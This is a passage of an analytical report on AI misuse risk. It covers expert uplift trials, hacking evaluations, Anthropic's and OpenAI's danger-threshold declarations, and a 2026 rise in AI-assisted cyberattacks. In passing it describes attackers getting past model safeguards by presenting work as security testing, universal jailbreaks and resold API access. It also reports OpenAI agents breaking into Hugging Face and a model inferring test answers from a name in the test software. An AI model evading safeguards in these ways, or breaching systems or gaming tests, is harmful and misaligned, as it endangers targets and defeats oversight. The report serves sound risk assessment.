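Experts were more restrained in their assessments. More than a dozen tried to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological or chemical attack, then rated its help on a scale from zero to four. The median rating was two, meaning that it would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a three, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a four. Several experts said the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that this might be partly because they couldn't spot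 its mistakes there.

A trial with experts would be difficult to run. The organizer, writing for METR, notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that dangerous research needs closer oversight. Even the novice trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology test. The organizer considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

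Trials also lag behind model releases. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and another six months passed before the results appeared. The organizer proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs little. A trial could therefore give older and newer models to different groups under identical conditions, which would directly measure how people's performance changes with model capability.

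Even a well-run trial might underestimate what AI makes possible. Participants in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although models can often help explain a failed experiment from a photo. People may get better at using AI with practice, and other companies may build tools around a model months after its release. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not be enough.

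### From chatbots to agents in hacking

RAND's research on hacking shows how quickly a result can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial asked 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to attempt three simulated multi-step attacks. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

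AI made no statistically significant difference to the completion rate for most of the attacks. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

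Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped most at the start of an attack, where it seemed to give novices some basic skills and the motivation to go on. Similarly, people with AI in the Active Site trial got further but did not finish more often. In both cases, a count of completed attacks or procedures would miss most of the benefit. But early progress adds to hazard only if it eventually leads some people to finish.

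Unlike Active Site, RAND left the models' safeguards in place. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. The safeguards therefore blocked some help, and the trial might have measured more uplift without them.

In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer by itself. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had eight hours. According to Sperisen and colleagues, running all the challenges cost less than $20, and the prompts contained no real hacking knowledge. A person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

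The model and the way of using it had changed together, so we can't tell from RAND's results how much each change mattered. AISI's hacking tests, in which models work alone, are good evidence that the models themselves improved. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

But six months of model progress seems too little to explain the whole change. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. For success at a task to rise from 5% to 95%, the horizon would have to grow 19-fold, even if success falls quite sharply as tasks get longer (b = 2 in the earlier formula). This comparison is rough, because the formula describes models working alone and not people with chatbots, but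 it suggests that the switch to agents explains much of the jump.

This may be because an agent can run a command, read the error message and try something else within seconds, while a person using a chatbot has to try each suggestion on the target and report the result. A novice may not know which details to report. If participants went wrong at those steps, the models of August 2025 might have solved many of the same challenges if they had been run as agents. RAND could check by running those older models as agents, or by giving people the newer models as chatbots.

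AI agents may not help everyone equally. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from agents, but less skilled teams did worse with them. The data come from Hack The Box, which ran the contest, and the two groups of teams may have differed in more than their use of AI. In RAND's chatbot trial, novices appeared to gain more, so it's still unclear who benefits most.

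If novices can hand over an entire attack to an AI agent, their chance of success depends mainly on what the agent can do alone. The hazard from novices could then jump when a company releases a convenient agent, even if its model is hardly more capable than the previous one. Developers who test the model as an agent from the start would detect the danger in advance, but they could miss it in a trial with chatbots. In biology, an agent could take over the planning, but somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

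## When developers declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold

Developers rely on tests and trials like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their policies sort models into a few levels of danger. From May 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least five times that a model had reached a level for the first time. These announcements don't necessarily show that hazard rises in steps, because in three of the five cases the developer said only that it could no longer rule the level out, and some of the underlying test results had barely changed.

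### How test results become levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. Both companies define their levels by what a model can do or help people do, not by a test score. The table summarizes the definitions, with Anthropic's as of May 2025.

| Company and area | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
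| Anthropic, CBRN weapons | ASL-3: significantly helps people with basic technical training | ASL-4: substantially helps a state program with moderate resources |
| Anthropic, AI research | ASL-4: does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-5: dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: helps a novice pursue a known threat | Critical: helps an expert pursue a new one |
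| OpenAI, hacking | High: removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High: matches a good mid-career research engineer | Critical: fully automates AI research |

Higher levels require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two requirements for ASL-3: the model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its files must be protected from theft by most non-state attackers. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level.

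Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each has an earlier alert threshold, which gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for help with CBRN weapons.

Anthropic used two kinds of test to assign a model a single level. Most were "rule-out" tests, which can show only that a model lacks the dangerous ability. "Rule-in" tests, which can show that a model has the ability, are harder and usually involve trials with people. When a model did too well for Anthropic to rule the ability out, its practice was to apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had it.

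The more uncertain a developer is, the more this caution affects the timing. Suppose a developer thinks a dangerous ability appears at a time horizon of 16 hours, but could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking, models will reach four hours about nine months before they reach 16, and 64 hours about nine months after. A developer that acts when it can no longer rule the ability out will declare a crossing about 19 months earlier than one that waits for proof, even though capability follows the same smooth curve in both cases.

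These are the five announcements:

| Date | Model | Level | Conclusion | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, CBRN weapons | Could not rule it out | Better results in planning and virology tasks | Filters for biological weapons, tighter protection of the model's files |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as High as a precaution | No definitive evidence | High safeguards switched on |
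| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, hacking | Could not rule it out | Passed all three of OpenAI's tests | Monitoring, identity checks for some users |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, hacking | Reached | Working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system | Delays, isolation, monitoring, restricted access |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Reached | Evaluations of research ability | More monitoring and alignment checks |

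### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was well below the ASL-3 threshold, but that later models might soon be close to it. It then decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. The timing of the protections therefore depended partly on the release schedule.

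When the results for Opus 4 came in, they were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 | – | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | – | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

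In the virology tasks, an agent had to plan the whole process of obtaining a virus, including the DNA sequences and the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of them. Its gains came mainly from designing the sequences on a computer, which fits the pattern in trials with people. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about biological weapons, although Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test was uninformative because Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the experts' average.

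In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift was below the level that Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic decided the result was too close to that level to rule out ASL-3, which is reasonable given that the groups had only eight to ten people. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have given an uplift of almost 2.9.

Outside experts also influenced the decision. Biosecurity staff at the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

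Anthropic used judgment rather than a formula to turn all this evidence into a safety level. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic concluded that it was below ASL-3 and released it with the ordinary protections. Deloitte had found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, and in the planning trial it gave much less uplift than Opus 4. Anthropic may well have been right, but a reader could not have predicted its decision from the scores and thresholds alone.

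Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It was still studying the question and said it might return to the weaker protections if they were enough. It added that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still described the decision as a precaution, and the Opus 4 family was then still the only one under ASL-3 protections.

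In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI questioned whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the decision. The evaluations support the decision as a precaution, but they are weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. The only laboratory evidence Anthropic reports is a 2024 pilot in which eight people performed basic procedures and an earlier Claude model gave no detectable benefit. The later Active Site trial, in which novices could use Opus 4, was too small to settle the question.

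Anthropic designed the protections for long attacks with many steps, because biosecurity experts it consulted said that models would add to the risk mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. The main defence was therefore against universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. To protect the model's files, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to authorize sensitive actions.

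### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI made its first High designation for biology two months later, on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a model in the same family as the existing o3, with tools for extended research, web browsing and running code. The new tools may therefore have contributed as much to the designation as any new knowledge. OpenAI had said in June that its models were approaching High in biology and that it was strengthening its safeguards. It has since treated its main models as High in biology.

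For hacking, too, OpenAI said in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but that it expected models to cross it "in the near future". The next coding model was still below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why OpenAI could no longer rule out High for this model. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each took three skills: finding and exploiting serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or stay hidden. It chose one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests have no active defenders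 and are tidier than real networks.

Two of the three scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex in hacking competitions. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it exploited flaws in web applications 90% of the time, up from 87%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High on consistency. If CVE-Bench was the test it failed, the two models differed on that test by only about three successes in 102 attempts, because OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each.

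The third test, Cyber Range, showed a larger gain. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had just added four of the scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of them while the older models solved none. On the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine.

OpenAI's scoring method can also exaggerate the gain. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 4% of attempts has about an even chance of passing, and one that succeeds in 15% has a 93% chance. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore turn several failures into passes.

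Besides scoring higher, GPT-5.3-Codex completed without help a scenario that earlier models had managed only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. It had to notice that a server was running altered software, find a copy of that software, work out how it functioned and then exploit it. It also coordinated an attack over an unreliable connection, which no earlier model had done reliably.

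Irregular's tests of the same models showed no general jump:

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not designated High in hacking, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular used different software to run the models, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a sudden increase in hazard in February 2026.

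The public announcement was less cautious than the system card. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the company said it lacked definitive evidence of this. In a plot of designations over time, this date therefore shows when OpenAI became too unsure to rule out the ability, which may not be when a model acquired it.

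OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and by monitoring conversations for signs of attacks. People who often used the model's riskier abilities had to verify their identity to keep full access. OpenAI expected such abilities to spread quickly in any case, and thought helping defenders would matter more in the medium term.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

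On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model two days later.

OpenAI introduced many of the safeguards with the first announcement. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, isolated its test environments for the model, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including its written reasoning. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

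By September, OpenAI had direct evidence of the ability that the Critical level describes. Astra had far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in the exploit tests. In another test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. According to the system card, Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents, and after 29 hours it had combined several previously unknown flaws into a working attack.

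The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a well-defended operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

In this case, test results rose sharply along with the designation. On a new set of 22 challenges modelled on software in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded at ten and GPT-5.6 Sol at one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so memorization could explain little of the difference. Astra also fully solved 99% of a set of reverse-engineering problems within four attempts, compared with 69% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

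A stricter reading of "many" or "hardened" in OpenAI's definition could have delayed the designation, though it would not have changed the size of Astra's improvement over Sol. The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has published details of attacks on two. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

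OpenAI released the model despite its Critical designation, but with restrictions and added monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organizations on the first day and for all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also extended its monitoring for unauthorized actions to all outside use of Astra with tools, which took significant computing power.

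### High for AI self-improvement

The most recent crossing concerns models that speed up AI research. Such a model does not necessarily make any attack easier by itself, but Anthropic warns that progress could become too fast for current ways of assessing and reducing risk. In the rule from the first section, such a model mainly increases g, the growth rate of capability, so the leak share has to fall faster even if the elasticity stays the same.

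In February 2026, OpenAI could rule out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in September, GPT-6 Astra was still below it. One of OpenAI's main tests used 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was higher than Sol's score but below OpenAI's threshold.

On 17 November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached High. The smaller advance in version number is consistent with what is known about the size of the improvement. If OpenAI used the same 41 bugs and the same threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored at most 28% higher than its predecessor, because a perfect score would be only nine more bugs. The test therefore could not have shown a much larger gain in research ability, even if there was one.

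No one can reconstruct the trend over the whole year from published scores, because OpenAI changed its tests between February and September. Models were nearing the maximum score on one of the old tests, and some problems on another turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions.

The date is also uncertain because an internal model may have reached this level earlier. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally. For this kind of danger, internal use matters at least as much as public release, since a developer can use a model to speed up its own research long before selling access to it. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach High, so the choice of which model to release can also determine when the public learns that a threshold has been crossed.

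### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic reduced the role of thresholds in February 2026, when it adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier version, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and reaching a threshold triggered a defined set of protections. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

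Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, the company has to discuss how the model changes the conclusions of the previous report. Anthropic first did this in April 2026, for Mythos Preview.

The change makes sense if hazard rises smoothly, because any single line between "safe enough" and "dangerous" is then arbitrary. Applying one to Opus 4 had also taken a lot of judgment, and Anthropic had already written in 2025 that its autonomy thresholds had no "bright line" at which models became concerning. An overall assessment can also include how well safeguards work, how many people have access and what other companies' models can do.

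But the new approach makes it easier for a developer to put off acting. A threshold commits the company in advance and lets outsiders check whether it did what it promised. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), critics of Anthropic also object to its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

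Comparing each model with its predecessor can miss the crossing of an important threshold when changes are gradual. Anthropic itself had pointed this out in 2025, when it declined to treat a flat score on a creative biology test as strong evidence of safety. If five successive models each improve by 20%, the last will be about 2.5 times as capable as the model that preceded them, even if nobody considered any single improvement significant. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same older one. Anthropic did so when it released Opus 4.5 and promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models more capable than that one, a commitment it repeated in the Opus 4.6 system card.

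Mythos Preview also exposed a gap in the older system of levels. The model was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, but Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic still gave access only to selected organizations. It had strong evidence of the model's ability, whereas for Opus 4 it had announced a threshold crossing without proof that the model had the relevant ability.

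### Steps in policy and steps in capability

The dates when developers declared that models had crossed a threshold are therefore a poor guide to how sharply hacking ability rose. It jumped with Mythos Preview, which crossed no formal threshold, and with GPT-6 Astra, which did. GPT-5.3-Codex also crossed one, but its gains were small or uneven. A plot of the declared danger levels over time would show equally sharp steps for the two OpenAI models.

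Saturated tests alone can lead a developer to declare a crossing. A developer can rule out a danger level only while models still fail at something relevant. Once they pass every test it has, it can no longer rule the level out, even if they lack the full ability. By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind its February decision, the hacking competitions and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. Harder tests can allow developers to rule out a level again, provided they measure the intended ability.

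OpenAI has had trouble with this in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the test of picking the protein design that binds to its target, which is worse than random guessing. A score that low can't be a clean measure of the model's knowledge, even if it looks reassuring. The model had not been told that exactly one design was correct. OpenAI retired the test after finding that some earlier versions had worked this out from a name in the test's software.

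One of the replacements requires the model to predict measurements it has not seen of how well bat coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored 0.42 and a version of it trained not to refuse scored 0.45, compared with 0.43 for Sol. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says the threshold is difficult to set. The similar scores are some evidence that Astra's jump in hacking ability did not extend to biological design.

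The intervals between levels are slightly more informative. In hacking, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in less than seven months. OpenAI declared High as a precaution but had direct evidence for Critical, so the real interval may have been shorter. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, time horizons would have grown about 2.7-fold in that time. Either the two levels are closer together than their definitions suggest, or hacking ability grew faster than the earlier trend. In biology, OpenAI's models had been at High for 16 months by November 2026 without reaching Critical.

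Hazard can also grow without a model reaching a new level. GPT-6.2 Astra and ChatGPT agent have the same rating for biology, even though models improved on several biology tests between the two releases. If a developer strengthened its safeguards only when a model reached a new level, residual risk would drop at each crossing and then climb with hazard until the next one. For example, a hazard that doubled every six months would grow more than sixfold over 16 months at the same level. OpenAI says it has instead strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February 2026, including those that did not cross a threshold.

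## Attacks and misuse seen in the world

Real attacks are evidence of what people have done with AI, whereas tests, trials and thresholds concern what they could do. These attacks reflect the risk that remains after safeguards stop some attempts. Cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, months after the first big jumps in AI's hacking ability, and many of the attackers used cheap models that were much less capable than the best ones. In biology, there are too few known cases to show any trend.

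### Faster and cheaper attacks

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs that security professionals had designed for testing defences, which let a language model carry out an attack step by step. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that these programs work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

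*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without suggesting how. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a well-known kind of flaw.

AI therefore seems to have increased the number of attacks more than the damage each one can do. In a risk model like that of Murray and colleagues, more attackers and more attempts raise expected harm even if nothing else changes. But many more routine break-ins may add little to the chance of a catastrophe, which would probably require breaking into better-defended systems.

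The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the best known of these programs. Its developer released ARTEX in July for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it by August. According to the FBI, it allows people with minimal expertise to run complex attacks on several targets at once, and some intruders gained high-level access within three hours of choosing a target. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

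A second warning followed on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's term for AI, describes worldwide campaigns since at least October. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. Attacks on such targets are closer to what people fear, but the warning doesn't show how many succeeded.

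Even the details of a single attack can be uncertain. The FBI's November alert describes an attack on users of the backup service ConnectWise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of their customers. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) published a version in which the attack had led only to "attempted sign-ins" at those customers. The second wording leaves open whether anyone got in, so the attack may not have been the huge breach that the first suggests.

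### The jump in Japan

Japan has monthly figures on leaks of personal data. Companies there must report leaks within three to five days of discovering them, and in 2026 the regulator published preliminary counts for the first time (*Double Trouble*, 2026). The table is based on the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorized Access* (2026, in Japanese).

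| Period in 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The total for these six and a half months is 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year.

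The rise in reports before October could fit a smooth relationship with model capability. Reports per day grew 1.8-fold from April to September. If the time horizons of attackers' models doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for frontier models, the elasticity of reports per day with respect to time horizon would be about 0.8. This assumes that better models caused the whole rise, which nobody has shown.

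The same calculation for September to October gives an elasticity of more than ten. Models did not become several times better at hacking in those weeks, so something else must have changed, perhaps the spread of ARTEX, which made hacking agents easy for novices to use.

A few attacks may also have produced many of the reports. The regulator notes that when a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report the same incident. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) cites a separate survey by the MM Research Institute, which found fewer than ten cases a month at providers of online business services until the summer. The survey found 52 such cases in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. One of the November attacks, on a service called KARTE, affected about 2,200 companies. If a quarter of them had filed reports, that attack alone would have produced 550,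 two-thirds as many as the regulator received in the first half of October.

The number of reports is then a poor guide to the number of attacks, but each of those companies may still have lost data. The same thing happened outside Japan in November, when attackers used a flaw in the website service Optimizely to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organizations. Harm can increase suddenly when many organizations depend on the same supplier, even if attackers improve only gradually.

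The regulator's table also does not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches as "thought" to involve AI, which is plausible given what British and American officials have found but is not a measurement.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

Researchers and companies register newly discovered software flaws in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

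If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number they exploit roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Direct counts of exploited flaws suggest a smaller rise, at least until the summer. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That number held steady even though many more flaws were being published. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a 67% increase in the monthly rate. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws published per month doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740.

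Exploitation also takes time to show up. Half of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws between January and June 2026 had already been public for more than 80 days. Many flaws published in the autumn have therefore not had time to reach the list, so the final share for 2026 could be higher than 1.4%.

The number of recorded flaws is a particularly poor measure of harm because defenders use AI too. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in that number to people searching for flaws with AI. When a researcher finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, attackers lose an opportunity, so the count could rise while the danger falls. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thinks frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

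Garrity reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The count also includes only reported flaws, so it leaves out any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret, unless someone else has since discovered it.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers found that hackers were getting better at using AI for this. The researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to quick attacks on known flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. When a defender finds a flaw, it therefore becomes less dangerous only where people install the update in time.

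The public tracker Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate exploited flaws as a share of recorded flaws. More organizations can now register flaws in the catalogue, which increases the number recorded even if the software and attackers' behavior stay the same. If some of the growth comes from more complete recording, a steady exploited share of 1.4% could hide a rising share among the kinds of flaws already recorded in 2025.

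The number of flaws counted as exploited, in turn, depends on who is watching. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put decoy copies of a medical records program online in November. Attackers were exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws entering the catalogue. VulnCheck eventually saw attacks on eight flaws in the program, all of which are on its own list of exploited flaws but not on the US government's.

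### Cheap models and delayed harm

Many of the attackers did not use the best models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models dominated, partly because they showed no obvious safeguards when users presented the work as security testing. The NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a developer's own computers. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference that many of them were succeeding with older models whose safeguards are easy to get around.

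Harm may therefore track the capability of models that anyone can get more closely than that of the best model. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, and attackers then still need tools that make the models easy to use. If so, a plot of harm against the best model's capability would show too little harm at first, then a rise that seemed sudden.

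There are two likely reasons attackers use a cheaper model. Safeguards and access limits may be keeping them from using the best models. If so, those models could be far more hazardous than the attacks so far suggest, and more of the hazard will become visible as open-weight models catch up. Alternatively, attackers may not need a better model, because so many organizations have left old flaws unfixed. A stronger model would then add little against those organizations but might let attackers breach better-defended ones.

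Both are probably true. The trade in resold model access suggests that some attackers want models they couldn't easily use otherwise, although they may just want a lower price or to hide their identity. Resold access also adds to the leak share, because it lets people get around a developer's checks.

Noticing the harm takes further time. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements concern slightly different things, but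 they suggest an increase can be well under way before officials recognize it.

If the first clear signs of harm appear six months after a new capability reaches the frontier, the best models will by then have time horizons about 2.4 times as long, at AISI's rate of growth. Statistics on current harm therefore cannot show that current frontier models are safe. In December, days after describing attacks that used familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which discusses the progress of frontier models.

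### Other explanations for the rise

Attack numbers can grow quickly without much help from AI. Kaye reports in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. At the end of that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hacking time horizon of only 16 minutes by AISI's measure. Autonomous agents can therefore hardly explain why incidents more than doubled, though AI may have helped the attackers in other ways, such as writing convincing emails.

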